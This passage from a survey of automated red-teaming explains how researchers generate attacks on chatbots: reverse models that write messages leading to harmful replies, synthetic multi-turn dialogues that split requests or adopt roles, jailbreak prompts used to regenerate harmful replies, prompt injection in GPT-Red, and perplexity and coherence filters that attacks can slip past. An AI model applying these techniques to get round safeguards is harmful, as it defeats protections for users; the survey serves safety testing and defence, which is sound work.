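This is the ratio in the decoding rule, multiplied over all the tokens, so favouring tokens with a high ratio at each step favours messages after which the reply is likely. Decoding this way only approximates the result for whole messages, because the model chooses each token before the rest of the message has been written.

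The message "What should I do?" could come before the reply "Just tell your boss you're ill", but it could also come before thousands of other replies. Suppose the reverse model gives this message a probability of 1 in 50 and the plain model gives it 1 in 100. The ratio is 2, so the message makes the reply twice as likely as it is in general. If the reverse model gives "I don't feel like going to work tomorrow" a probability of 1 in 500 and the plain model gives it 1 in 50,000, its ratio is 100. Without the $\beta$ factor, the vague question is ten times as likely to be generated as the specific message. With $\beta = 1$, the specific message is five times as likely as the vague one, and with $\beta = 2$ it is 250 times as likely.

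Dialogue researchers had already used a related idea. *Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (Yerram, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) cites several earlier attempts to make chatbots' replies more diverse by maximising the mutual information between message and reply. For a single message-reply pair, the mutual information is the logarithm of $P(c \mid r)/P(c)$.

With $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the average toxicity of the messages fell from 0.44 to 0.37, and the induction success rate rose from 0.63 to 0.72. Lowering toxicity while raising success is the rule's main achievement, because the two had risen together in the human messages. But perplexity also rose, from 26 to 43, so the messages became less like ordinary text.

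A possible reason is that the formula divides by the plain model's probability, which penalises common words and rewards rare ones. If the reverse model gives a token a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the plain model gives it 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 100, and $\beta = 2$ multiplies the token's weight by 10,000. A language model's estimates are least reliable for such rare tokens, so some of these boosts will go to words that don't fit. A developer could also screen out messages with a high perplexity, and some of the milder attacks would then fail because of their perplexity rather than their toxicity.

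The Bayesian argument also has a gap. It explains why a message would make one particular reply more likely according to the attacker's models, but the induction success rate counts any unsafe reply from the target. Zhang and colleagues only "suppose" that making the particular reply more likely helps raise that rate. If the starting reply is safe, the argument gives no reason to expect an unsafe answer. The rise from 0.63 to 0.72 supports their assumption for these chatbots, but a target that has learned to refuse may answer quite differently from what the attacker's models predict.

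### Why not write the messages directly?

Zhang and colleagues compare their method, reverse generation, with the direct generation used by Perez and colleagues, in which the red-team model writes messages without seeing a reply. They argue that reverse generation offers more control, because the researcher can choose the reply. They also expect more variety, because different replies call for different messages.

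The argument about variety is a good one for mode collapse. A reverse model that kept repeating one successful question would have a high loss, since the same question is unlikely to lead to both a reply about cooking and a reply about divorce. But the model's questions can be no more varied than the replies it works from. Chatbots tend to give vague answers such as "I don't know what you mean", which contain little information about the message that came before.

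The two papers' diversity scores can't be compared directly, because the papers report Self-BLEU on different scales and selected different human messages from BAD. A reader can only compare each method with the human baseline in its own paper. BAD+ was as diverse as its human baseline, while Gopher's questions after reinforcement learning came close to theirs only under the strongest KL penalty.

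Direct generation has a clear advantage because it can start from only a prompt. Reverse generation needs pairs of messages and replies, and BAD+ grew from 14,302 messages that had already worked. Zhang and colleagues also tried starting from 128 examples, which a small team could write in a few days. If each round generated three new messages per seed and added 51% of them to the seeds, the rate kept in the first round of BAD+, five rounds would turn 128 messages into about 13,600. This is optimistic, because a model given only 128 examples would probably write worse messages at first. Repeated rounds would also copy the classifiers' mistakes, since a message wrongly counted as a success becomes an example for the next model.

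### Training a chatbot on the messages

Zhang and colleagues then used BAD+ for defence through data curation, which means changing what a chatbot learns from, for instance by removing offensive replies or pairing provocative messages with safe ones. Training on highly inductive messages reduced the average induction success rate from 0.475 to 0.174.

That is a large improvement, although about one reply in six still counted as unsafe. The induction success rate also doesn't penalise unhelpful replies. A chatbot that answered every message with "Let's talk about something else" would score close to zero, as would one that gave thoughtful answers. A developer would also need to test ordinary conversation, because a defence can block proper answers, as Si and colleagues' safety filter did.

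The classifiers that select the messages also determine what counts as improvement, so if they misjudge a certain kind of reply, the training data and the test will contain the same error. This matters most in the categories that Zhang and colleagues enlarged, such as medicine, because both classifiers mainly detect offensive language and a dangerous medical answer can be polite.

The success rates on these old chatbots are a poor guide to current assistants. To use the method today, a developer would have to collect new replies and run the selection again. The public release, *Reverse Generation*, includes the code for this, but the replies in its data file all come from Plato2.

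### Reverse models on newer systems

Working backwards from a reply is difficult even for a good language model, because a short reply such as "Yes, of course" could follow almost anything. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, trained a model to read and write text from the last token to the first. Given a toxic sentence, the model proposed text likely to come before it, and a search procedure refined the proposals. The paper compared this method with GCG, a well-known attack that uses the target model's gradients. On Pythia-160M, a small text generator, the refined texts made toxic continuations more probable than GCG's texts did, and they were also more likely to work on another model, Llama 2.

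Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, fitted the reverse model to one target, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, had Llama answer them, and trained another copy of Llama to predict each prompt from its answer. This swaps prompt and answer as BAD+ does, but uses ordinary conversations as training data instead of successful attacks.

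Li and colleagues then added the step that the BAD+ model lacked. Their reverse model wrote several prompts for the same harmful reply, and they checked which prompts made that reply more probable from Llama. This let them measure $P(r \mid c)$ on the target itself, whereas BAD+ had estimated it indirectly with Bayes' rule. They used direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse examples, to make the reverse model more likely to write prompts like the better ones.

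Li and colleagues tested the method on 50 requests that a model should refuse. For each request, they sampled 25 prompts and used the one that made the harmful reply most probable. The reverse model succeeded on 42% of the requests before preference training and 98% after. When the target had to produce an exact harmful sentence, preference training raised the success rate from 2.6% to 98.8%. GPT-4 judged the replies to the 50 requests, and the researchers acknowledge that it produces some false positives, but the exact-sentence test needed no judgement about harm.

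The reverse model alone wrote prompts that were on the right subject but often failed to draw the intended reply. This suggests why the simpler method had looked so effective in 2022. In that work, any unsafe reply counted as a success, the chatbots gave unsafe replies easily, and the model had learned only from messages that worked. A target with safety training often refuses messages that could plausibly have preceded the harmful reply.

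The successful prompts also depended on what people had already tried. Li and colleagues sent the prompts developed on Llama-3.1 8B to other models. Across the 50 requests, they worked 98% of the time on a larger Llama and 26% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because WildChat may contain attacks written by its users, the researchers repeated the training with UltraChat, a synthetic collection. Success stayed at 100% on the original target but fell to 88% on the larger Llama and to zero on Claude. These rates are imprecise with only 50 requests, though a fall from thirteen successes to none is unlikely to be chance. The reverse model had apparently learned tricks from human attackers that worked on other models more often than the ones it found by itself.

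*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) avoids training a reverse model by using a language model that represents message and reply together and can fill in either one. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, cautions that developers usually filter harmful text out of the data for such models, so the models' estimates of what would come before a harmful reply may be unreliable. Fine-tuning on adversarial pairs, as in BAD+, supplies some of the missing examples. Researchers are also still working on how to control the output. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues do this by having a model revise its text using a list of harmful principles.

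The same inversion can protect a chatbot. A user may hide a forbidden request in an elaborate story, and a filter that checks only that message may let it through. Yerram and colleagues took the chatbot's reply, had a reverse model write several questions that could have led to it, and passed those questions through the same filter. The reconstructed questions tend to be plain, which makes harmful requests easier for the filter to detect. If the filter rejected more than a set number of them, the system withheld the reply.

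At the strictest setting, the model that writes from the last token to the first caught nine of the eleven harmful questions that the filter had missed, and about 47% of a separate set of disguised requests. It blocked none of the harmless questions that resembled harmful ones, but it wrongly blocked 8% of the easy harmless ones. An ordinary model prompted to write the question caught all eleven and 64% of the disguised requests, but it also blocked 17% of the harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. Eleven questions are too few for a firm comparison, and the defence requires several extra generations for every reply.

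Li and colleagues also restrict their attacks to a single prompt and leave longer conversations to future work. A reverse model for conversation would have to predict the user's message from the reply and everything said before that message, $P(x_i \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, y_{i-1}, y_i)$. To learn this, it would need training conversations in which each turn depends on the earlier ones, and Zhang and colleagues found too few of those in BAD.

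## How is a conversation built around a harmful question, comment or document?

Context synthesis generates a whole conversation around the harmful text, rather than the single message a reverse model adds. Researchers usually prompt a general-purpose model such as GPT-4 to write the conversation, so they need few or no example conversations.

A researcher could use a mildly rude sentence, such as "My neighbour is a lazy slob", as the last message a user writes to a chatbot, as a comment in a forum thread, or as raw material for a conversation in which the sentence may not appear. The choice matters because a red-team model learns from the user's messages, and not all of these conversations contain user messages worth imitating.

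### The last message to a chatbot

If the sentence comes last, earlier messages have to lead up to it. The user might ask how often a lawn needs mowing, then say that the man next door hasn't mowed his since May, and finish with "Write him a note saying he's a lazy slob." The final message makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier ones.

*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a test set built around this kind of back-reference, which linguists call coreference. The researchers took 100 harmful prompts from each of the 14 categories in the existing BeaverTails collection and had GPT-4 expand each prompt into a three-turn dialogue. The last turn asks for the same thing as the original prompt but identifies its subject only by referring back to earlier turns. Where GPT-4's safety training interfered, the researchers repaired the prompt by hand. In a sample of 50 dialogues,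 they found three whose final question had changed its meaning or lost its force.

The 1,400 dialogues cost about \$400, or 29 cents each. Yu and colleagues call this expensive, although Ganguli and colleagues had paid their crowdworkers \$1.50 to \$1.90 per conversation.

CoSafe served only as a benchmark. Yu and colleagues gave five open models both the original prompts and the dialogues, and a classifier judged the replies. With the dialogues, the share of harmful replies rose from 14.5% to 39.4% for Llama 2, from 34.7% to 53.5% for Alpaca and from 7.4% to 13.5% for ChatGLM3. It hardly changed for Mistral and fell from 34.9% to 11% for Llama 3. The researchers found that Llama 3 refused more of the questions, and they think the added context sometimes helped models recognise the danger. Weakened final questions can't explain much of that fall if only three in 50 were affected, so inventing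 a conversation around a harmful request can evidently make a model more likely to refuse it.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *SafeMT* for models that accept images. They started from 2,000 harmful queries, each with an image, and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns around every query, for a total of 8,000 dialogues. The query and image stay the same across the four lengths, so a tester can compare short and long approaches to the same request. Some dialogues give the user a fictional role, while others begin with harmless talk about the image and introduce the harmful subject later. Across the 17 models tested, attacks tended to succeed more often in longer dialogues.

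In SafeMT, the generating models wrote the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages, and when a reply contained a refusal, the researchers edited the exchange to keep it risky. The target model then receives a history in which an assistant has already cooperated for several turns. If the target had written its own replies, it might have refused at the second turn, and the rest of the conversation would never have taken place. SafeMT therefore measures how a model behaves after a cooperative start, but it can't show how often such a start would occur. An eight-turn dialogue also contains more cooperative replies for the target to imitate than a two-turn one, which may explain part of the rise with length.

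One solution is to write only the user's side. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) expands single questions into a series of user messages, which leaves the target free to give its own replies. The dialogues have up to ten turns. Of those used for reinforcement learning, 75.4% have at least seven turns, compared with 20% of those in SafeMT. But a message written in advance can't react to the target's last reply. If the target has already offered to write the rude note, a message trying to persuade it will look odd.

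Zhu and colleagues also used their dialogues for defense. They fine-tuned a small model on 7,000 samples to read a dialogue and predict the harmful query behind it, so that the system could remind the chatbot of the relevant safety rule. This task is the reverse of context synthesis, which starts from a known query, so the researchers already had the correct answers and didn't need to pay anyone to label the dialogues.

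In both datasets, the harmful text came from a person or an earlier project. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models using Chain of Utterances for Safety-Alignment* (Bhardwaj and Poria, 2023) used ChatGPT to generate it. ChatGPT listed ten topics with ten subtopics each, then wrote 20 harmful questions per subtopic. Two subtopics never yielded enough questions, which left 1,960. One of the topics is mathematics and logic, and few of its roughly 200 questions seem likely to worry a developer.

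For each question, ChatGPT wrote a complete conversation between a questioner who wants the information and an assistant who stays harmless. This is the "chain of utterances" in the paper's title. The questioner can ask the original question outright or approach it indirectly, by starting with harmless enquiries, asking for the information in pieces or setting the request in fiction. Before each message, it writes out private thoughts about the last reply and what to try next. Bhardwaj and Poria repeated the process five times per question and obtained 9,536 conversations of about seven turns each, which they call the blue data.

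They then made a harmful counterpart, the red data. They kept the questioner's messages and regenerated the assistant's replies using a jailbreak prompt, instructions designed to get round a model's safety training. This produced 7,356 usable conversations, with an average of 4.7 per question in mathematics and logic but only 2.3 in health and medicine, where a harmful answer would matter more. The blue and red data together form HarmfulQA. Bhardwaj and Poria used it to make a chatbot, Vicuna, safer by training it towards the blue replies and away from the red ones.

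### Planning the conversation before writing it

A model that writes a conversation from start to finish can drift off topic or reach the harmful request too soon. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) avoided this by planning the conversation separately from writing it. They wanted long attacks to train classifiers that block harmful messages and replies.

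The red-team model first outlines the entire attack in stages, each a brief description of one turn or part of a turn. It then writes the text for each stage. An outline for the neighbour example might have four stages: ask about lawn care, describe the overgrown lawn next door, request a polite note, and request a ruder version. The first stage could then become a message asking whether grass grows faster after rain. Because the outline sets the end of the conversation before the model writes the opening, early messages can prepare for later ones. The model can also rewrite one stage and keep the others.

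Even with planning, many of the successful attacks drew harmful text that didn't answer the question they had started from. Classifiers trained on these attacks did worse in Sharma and colleagues' evaluations, so the team screened them out. When the team used the remaining attacks at all, those attacks and a similar number of harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects generally made up less than 2% of the classifiers' training examples.

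This process did not train the red-team model itself. Sharma and colleagues put earlier successes into its prompt as examples, much as Perez and colleagues had done with their few-shot questions.

### One comment in a thread

In a forum, the comments around the rude sentence can change what it means. If someone has asked what people have overheard at residents' meetings, "My neighbour is a lazy slob" reads as a quotation. The same sentence is bullying when it replies to a comment inviting everyone to gang up on the man at number 12.

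In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) created such pairs on purpose. They took 2,520 statements about eight identity groups from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection, and had GPT-4o write one harmful and one benign context for each. Each context consists of two Reddit-style comments, one before the statement and one after it, and the statement's wording stays the same. After discarding poor contexts, they kept 4,302 of the 5,040.

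People inside and outside the targeted groups then rated the statements, first alone and then in context. Context changed individual labels in both directions, although the overall share labelled toxic stayed at 40%. It tended to turn harmless labels into toxic ones for statements about Muslims, women and Black people, and toxic labels into harmless ones for the other five groups. Suvarna and colleagues used the ratings to test and train toxicity classifiers. Existing classifiers averaged 63.6% accuracy on the whole set and 59.6% on the statements with context.

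Collecting new ratings was a sensible precaution, since an invented context can make a label wrong. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) compared a classifier that saw only a post with one that also saw background written by a language model. On a test set of more than 4,000 posts, the background made the classifier miss 158 hateful posts it would otherwise have caught and raise 187 new false alarms. These counts leave out the posts where the background helped. The paper attributes the false alarms to the prompt, which asked the language model to connect the background with possible hate speech and may have led it to invent a connection. A red team runs the same risk when it asks a model to make a harmless remark "fit" a hostile thread, and would then be testing its target on hostility that the original text never contained.

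The paired contexts would suit red teaming well. If a chatbot endorses the neighbour remark in the hostile thread but not in the other one, the difference must come from the surrounding comments or from chance variation in its replies. The comment after the statement is less useful, because the chatbot has to answer at that point. A developer would have to remove the comment or keep it as an example of a reply the chatbot shouldn't give.

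*Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) instead starts with an existing thread and has a model, playing a forum user with a particular personality, write a harmful response to the last comment. These responses are used to test classifiers. This method needs no stock of harmful text, but safety training often makes models refuse to write abuse. For the most openly abusive categories, explaining the research purpose lowered the refusal rate by about 31 percentage points on average. In context synthesis, the offensive text already exists, and the model writes only the conversation around it.

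### Turning a document into a dialogue

A complaint to the council might include the sentences "My neighbour is a lazy slob. He hasn't cut his grass since May." Someone could turn this into a dialogue by inserting "What is your neighbour like?" before the first sentence and "What has he done?" before the second. Dai, Chaganty and colleagues at Google automated this process in *Dialog Inpainting* (2022). They compare the task to overhearing one side of a phone call and guessing the other.

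To train the model, they took complete dialogues and hid one utterance at a time. If a dialogue consists of utterances $u_1, \ldots, u_T$ and the hidden one is $u_t$, the model learns to restore it by minimising

$$-\log p_\theta(u_t \mid u_1, \ldots, u_{t-1}, \diamond, u_{t+1}, \ldots, u_T),$$

where $\diamond$ marks the gap. The model was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a text-to-text model.

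They then treated a document as a dialogue with every second utterance missing. The document's sentences $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ become the lines of its writer, and an imagined reader speaks in between. An opening line $s_0$, in which the writer offers to answer questions about the document's subject, encourages the model to fill the gaps with questions. It fills them in order. For gap $i$ it sees the opening line, everything said so far and the next sentence, and it produces the question $\hat{u}_i$ from

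$$p_\theta(\hat{u}_i \mid s_0, \hat{u}_1, s_1, \ldots, \hat{u}_{i-1}, s_{i-1}, s_i).$$

If $s_i$ is the chatbot's reply, a reverse model for whole conversations would have to estimate this probability. If the document is harmful, its sentences become the chatbot's harmful replies, and the invented questions are the messages that lead up to them. A red-team model could learn from those questions.

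Dai and colleagues used the method for a different purpose, to train a search system that finds passages answering a question asked in the middle of a conversation. They applied the method to 11.4 million passages from Wikipedia and 8.4 million from the web, using at most the first six sentences of each, and trained the system on the resulting dialogues. Nobody has to write these dialogues, so their number is limited almost entirely by the amount of text available.

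For red teaming, the main weakness would be that many of the questions don't depend on earlier turns. In dialogues made from 200 passages, raters judged that 51% to 58% of the model's questions followed up on the conversation, depending on its training data, compared with 47% in a human-written collection based on the same passages. Most of the model's other questions stayed on the topic but would have made sense without the history. The model also has access to only one sentence ahead, so it can't use the first question to prepare for the fifth answer, which would be possible with an outline.

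Newer general-purpose models can do much of this from instructions alone. *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation* (2024) prompts a model to write a question, an answer that the documents support, and a follow-up question, then has a model check the result for consistency.

A document can also supply only the theme of a conversation. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and rewrote those scoring 4 or 5 as dialogues between a user and an assistant. The user makes a harmful request, which has to match the page only in its type of harm. The assistant declines, explains why and, where it can, suggests something better. For example, the council letter might become a dialogue in which the user asks for a leaflet insulting the neighbour and the assistant refuses but offers to draft a friendly note.

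Maini and colleagues called these dialogues RefuseWeb and included them in the text they used to train SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from scratch. Attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time on the finished model, compared with 38.8% without the safety measures. The improvement can't be credited to RefuseWeb alone, because they also filtered the training text, rewrote harmful pages as educational material and tagged dangerous passages.

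### From invented conversations to a red-team model

None of these collections trained a red-team model.

| Data | Built by | What stays fixed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSafe | Yu and colleagues | Meaning of the request | Benchmark |
| SafeMT | Zhu and colleagues | Query and image | Benchmark, training a safety moderator |
| HarmfulQA | Bhardwaj and Poria | The questioner's aim | Safety training for a chatbot |
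| Outlined attacks | Sharma and colleagues | The forbidden question | Classifier training |
| ModelCitizens | Suvarna and colleagues | Exact words of the statement | Classifier training and testing |
| Inpainted dialogues | Dai and colleagues | Exact words of the document | Training a search system |
| RefuseWeb | Maini and colleagues | Type of harm | Safety training from scratch |

When Bhardwaj and Poria fine-tuned Vicuna, they calculated the loss only on the assistant's replies and ignored the questioner's messages. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) instead calculated the loss only on the human messages in conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had written, which produced a red-team model that writes like the crowdworkers. Anyone could train a red-team model on HarmfulQA by making the same small technical change.

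The result would probably be poor, though. In the blue data, the assistant never gives in, so the questioner's messages are examples of failure. In the red data, the assistant does give harmful replies, but the jailbreak prompt caused them, and the questioner's messages are the same ones that had failed before. A model trained on either set would learn to write plausible conversations but get no evidence about which messages work. RefuseWeb has the same defect because every request in it is refused by design.

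No published study appears to carry out the full sequence of inventing a conversation around isolated harmful text, discarding the incoherent results and fine-tuning a red-team model on the rest. Yu and colleagues propose part of it as future work: fine-tuning an open model on CoSafe so that it can turn a single prompt into a dialogue by itself, mainly to save money. *Atoxia* (2024) starts with isolated harmful answers and trains a red-team model, but that model writes only one question and the opening words of the answer.

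In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to building a conversation around a harmful question, comment or document. They started with a short description of the harmful content that the attacker wants. They sorted known conversational attacks into four groups, such as splitting a request into harmless-looking parts and adopting a role, and wrote a few examples of each by hand. A model then used these examples to generate new attacks.

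Examples alone weren't enough, because the model copied their form and ignored the target's answers. Guo and colleagues therefore had the model write a brief thought before each message, assessing the conversation so far and choosing an approach. In the neighbour example, it might write that the chatbot has agreed the garden is a mess but has avoided criticising its owner, and that the next message should ask what sort of person lets a garden go. The questioner in HarmfulQA also has private thoughts, but ChatGPT writes both sides of that conversation at once. In MTSA, the red-team model learns to write thoughts that respond to the existing dialogue, along with its messages.

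Guo and colleagues then kept the synthetic conversations that were least similar to one another and fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot, on them. This variety gives later training many approaches to build on. But the selection doesn't check whether the turns follow from one another, so a nonsensical conversation could easily be kept because it resembles no other. Thinking about the last reply before writing each message should make such conversations rarer.

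After fine-tuning a first version of the red-team model, Guo and colleagues ran three rounds of further training. The model held conversations of up to five turns with its targets, and both it and the targets were trained on the outcomes. The researchers tested the red-team model against six models, using 200 requests from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. It succeeded in 58.1% of cases on average after the first round and 63.9% after the third, compared with 53.4% for the best competing method. An attack based on HarmfulQA succeeded in 26.7%, slightly less than the weakest single-message method.

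These figures suggest that red-team models that react to their target work better than conversations composed in advance, but the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure. They also don't show how much the invented conversations helped, because even the model that scored 58.1% had already practised against live targets. Success rose unevenly across targets between the first and third rounds, by 13 points on Vicuna and 7.5 points on both GPT-3.5 and Zephyr, but by only 1.5 points on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. With 200 requests per model, 1.5 points means three more successes, which could easily be luck.

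*RedCoder* trains a red-team model on synthetic conversations that succeeded in getting insecure code out of a model. Selecting for success provides evidence that the conversations work, which HarmfulQA lacks, but doesn't guarantee that they read naturally. *X-Teaming* (2025) used several cooperating models to plan and adapt attacks, generating 30,000 conversations from 10,000 descriptions of harmful behaviour. The collection is about 20 times the size of the largest earlier one of its kind, and was used in safety training for the models under attack.

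*SEMA* (2026) trains a red-team model to spread one harmful request over several messages. A language model helps set the reward by judging whether the conversation still has the original aim, which guards against the drift that Yu and colleagues found in CoSafe. But the red-team model writes all of the user's messages before the target has answered any, so its second message about the garden must make sense whether the target has sympathised, changed the subject or defended the neighbour.

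## How is invented context checked for coherence?

A red-team model that has to invent a conversation leading up to "My neighbour is a lazy slob" can fail in several ways. It may write garbled sentences, or clear ones that jump between unrelated topics such as lawn care and train times. It may write a coherent conversation that includes a line hardly anyone would type to a chatbot, such as "I wish to register a grievance concerning lawn maintenance". Or it may write a conversation that reads naturally but replaces the insult with an offer to lend the neighbour a mower.

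Invented context needs four separate checks, because a conversation can pass any three and fail the fourth. They test whether the text is fluent, whether a real user would write it, whether each turn follows from the last, and whether the conversation still carries the original harm.

*Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) gives practical reasons for wanting natural attacks. A language model can detect nonsense automatically, and nonsense can't reach a voice assistant because speech recognition turns sounds into ordinary words. A natural message may also come from a user who means no harm, so the failure it exposes is more likely to occur in normal use.

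### Measuring fluency with perplexity

The cheapest check is perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a message $x$ with tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)^{-1/N}.$$

Suppose a model gives the five tokens of a message probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is about 4. If an odd word with a probability of 0.00001 replaces the second token and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 25, and a filter with a cut-off of 20 rejects the message. In a fifty-token message with the same starting perplexity, the same change raises it only to 4.8. Because perplexity averages over all the tokens, a long conversation can have a low perplexity and still contain a turn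 that makes no sense.

Mehrabi and colleagues used perplexity to compare three attacks. They had DialoGPT play both sides of 100 ten-turn conversations and inserted an attack at the third turn. An existing method searches for a six-token string that makes toxic replies more likely, without requiring the string to be readable. These strings had an average perplexity of about 10 million under GPT-2. Adding a language-model term to the search lowered the average to about 10,000.

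Their own method finds single trigger words instead. It gives each word to the dialogue model along with the conversation so far, has the model write a full message, and selects the most toxic of these messages. The selected messages had an average perplexity of about 160, compared with 39 for undisturbed conversation.

Mehrabi and colleagues call these attacks "imperceptible", which is too strong. The messages would pass a check for garbled text, but a toxicity filter on user messages should catch many of them, since the method picks them for their toxicity. When the researchers picked the least toxic message instead, the attack was the weakest of those they tested.

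Milder wording can also make a message less fluent. In *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation*, Zhang and colleagues reported a rise in perplexity that came mainly from the setting that lowers toxicity. That setting alone raised perplexity from 26 to 38, while the setting meant to draw more unsafe replies raised it only to 31.

### Training for ordinary wording

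A developer can also build the fluency check into training. In *ASTPrompter* (2024), Hardy, Liu and colleagues rewarded a red-team model for messages that draw unsafe text and are also likely to occur. If $h$ is the conversation so far, $x$ the red-team model's message and $y$ the target's reply, the reward is

$$w_1\,u(y) + w_2\,u(x,y) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\log p_t(x \mid h).$$

Here $u$ is the probability of unsafe content according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The first term scores the reply alone, and the second scores the message and reply together, in case they are harmful only in combination. The last term is the negative logarithm of the message's perplexity, as measured by the target. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the penalty is 0.75 for a message with a perplexity of 20 and 1.27 for one with a perplexity of 160. The difference of about 0.5 is large because the term for the reply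 ranges only from 0 to 1.

The red-team model and the target were both copies of Llama-3.1 8B. The target had not been trained as an assistant and generated text by continuing the passage it was given. Every conversation began with a harmless Reddit text. At each turn, the red-team model wrote two alternative messages and the target answered both. Preference training then made the red-team model more likely to write messages like the one with the higher reward.

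With the trained red-team model, 39% of the target's outputs counted as unsafe, compared with 2.6% for an untrained one and 7.4% for the best competing method. Training raised the average log perplexity of the messages from 3.07 to 3.67, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 21 to 39. These values aren't comparable with the GPT-2 figures because different language models assign different probabilities to the same text.

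Hardy and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 to avoid text like the attacks, which made its replies about 45% less unsafe on average. They didn't repeat this with less likely attacks, so the result doesn't show that ordinary wording made the examples more useful.

Low perplexity is not evidence that a human wrote a message. In their comparison, the human-written messages from BAD had an average log perplexity of 4.28, or a perplexity of about 72, which made them less likely under the target model, on average, than the trained model's attacks. The least likely attack had a perplexity of about 1,900, while the least likely BAD message reached about 1.5 million. A cut-off of 2,000 would therefore have passed every machine-written attack and rejected at least one human message. The BAD messages came from a different kind of conversation, which may explain part of the gap.

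### Does each turn follow from the last?

Perplexity says more about coherence when the model scores the same message twice, with and without the earlier conversation. The difference

$$\frac{1}{N}\big[\log p(x \mid h) - \log p(x)\big]$$

shows how much the history helps to predict the message. After the question "When did he last cut the grass?", the answer "Not since May" might have a perplexity of 6, compared with 60 on its own. The difference is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A sentence about train times might have a perplexity of 30 in both cases, so it scores zero despite being perfectly fluent. The measure has an obvious loophole, though, because a message that simply repeats the previous turn is very easy to predict and scores well.

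Another option is a next-sentence classifier, which judges whether one passage really followed another. Google's BERT, an older language model, learned partly from this task. A developer could train a similar classifier for dialogue on genuine pairs of turns and on false pairs with a randomly chosen second turn. Random turns are usually about something else, so the classifier may learn only to match topics. It could then accept a user saying "He hasn't mowed it since May" and, in the next turn, "He mowed it yesterday." False pairs drawn from the same conversation would make the training harder and more useful.

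Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, describe toxicity classifiers that use BERT's two-part input, with the earlier conversation in one part and the new comment in the other. They also found that a new post in a Twitter thread may respond to any earlier post. A coherence filter should therefore use the whole history, because one that compares each post only with the one before it would reject many genuine replies.

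People can also judge these relationships, though this costs more. Mehrabi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate each attack's fluency, its relevance to the earlier messages and the coherence of the whole conversation, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Three workers rated each of 100 conversations for each of three attacks. The attacks that the dialogue model wrote scored highest on all three qualities, and the unreadable strings scored lowest. Agreement between the workers was moderate, with Fleiss's kappa between 0.44 and 0.59. The workers didn't rate conversations without attacks, so the study doesn't measure how close the best attacks came to ordinary chatbot conversation.

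A second experiment in the same paper separates fluency from coherence more clearly. One defence replaced toxic replies with a ready-made suggestion to talk about something else. The suggestion was ordinary English, which a perplexity filter would be unlikely to reject, but raters gave it poor scores for relevance.

### Would a real user write this?

In ModelCitizens, Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o invent Reddit comments as context for statements that targeted a group. They asked people from that group whether each context followed the natural flow of a Reddit thread and made sense for the statement and the group. About 85% of the contexts passed.

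The pass rate is hard to interpret. Raters could choose "very unrealistic", "moderately realistic" or "very realistic", so a slightly odd context probably got the middle rating. If that counted as a pass, the test removed only the worst cases. The prompt also asked GPT-4o for slang, sarcasm and references to upvotes, and a thread with all of these can still look like a caricature of Reddit. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model affected the contexts' realism and suggest using real examples from online platforms or human-written contexts in future work.

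Including real threads in the same rating task would have provided a baseline. An 85% pass rate for invented contexts would be excellent if 88% of real threads had passed, but much less impressive if 99% had. A stricter test would show raters one real and one invented conversation and ask which is real. If they can't tell the difference, they will be right about half the time. With 200 independent judgements, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

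When OpenAI trains its red-team model to steer conversations towards help that a chatbot should refuse, it rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In GPT-Red's training more generally, an invalid attack earns zero reward. The model therefore learns to write what the check accepts. This is useful if the check is accurate, but it also rewards the model for finding the check's mistakes.

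GPT-Red also trains on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or email. To keep these attacks plausible, the red-team model may change only what an outsider could realistically control, for example a single search result but not the search tool itself. OpenAI sometimes also limits the length of the attack or requires the format that the tool normally returns. These rules don't require the hidden text to sound like a customer, and OpenAI enforces them with a mix of ordinary code and language-model judges.

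A plausibility filter makes sense for a developer who wants to find failures that ordinary users might run into. But determined attackers will paste gibberish into a chat if it works. A developer preparing for skilled attackers would get a false sense of security from the filter, because it removes some of the attacks they would use.

### Is the original harm still there?

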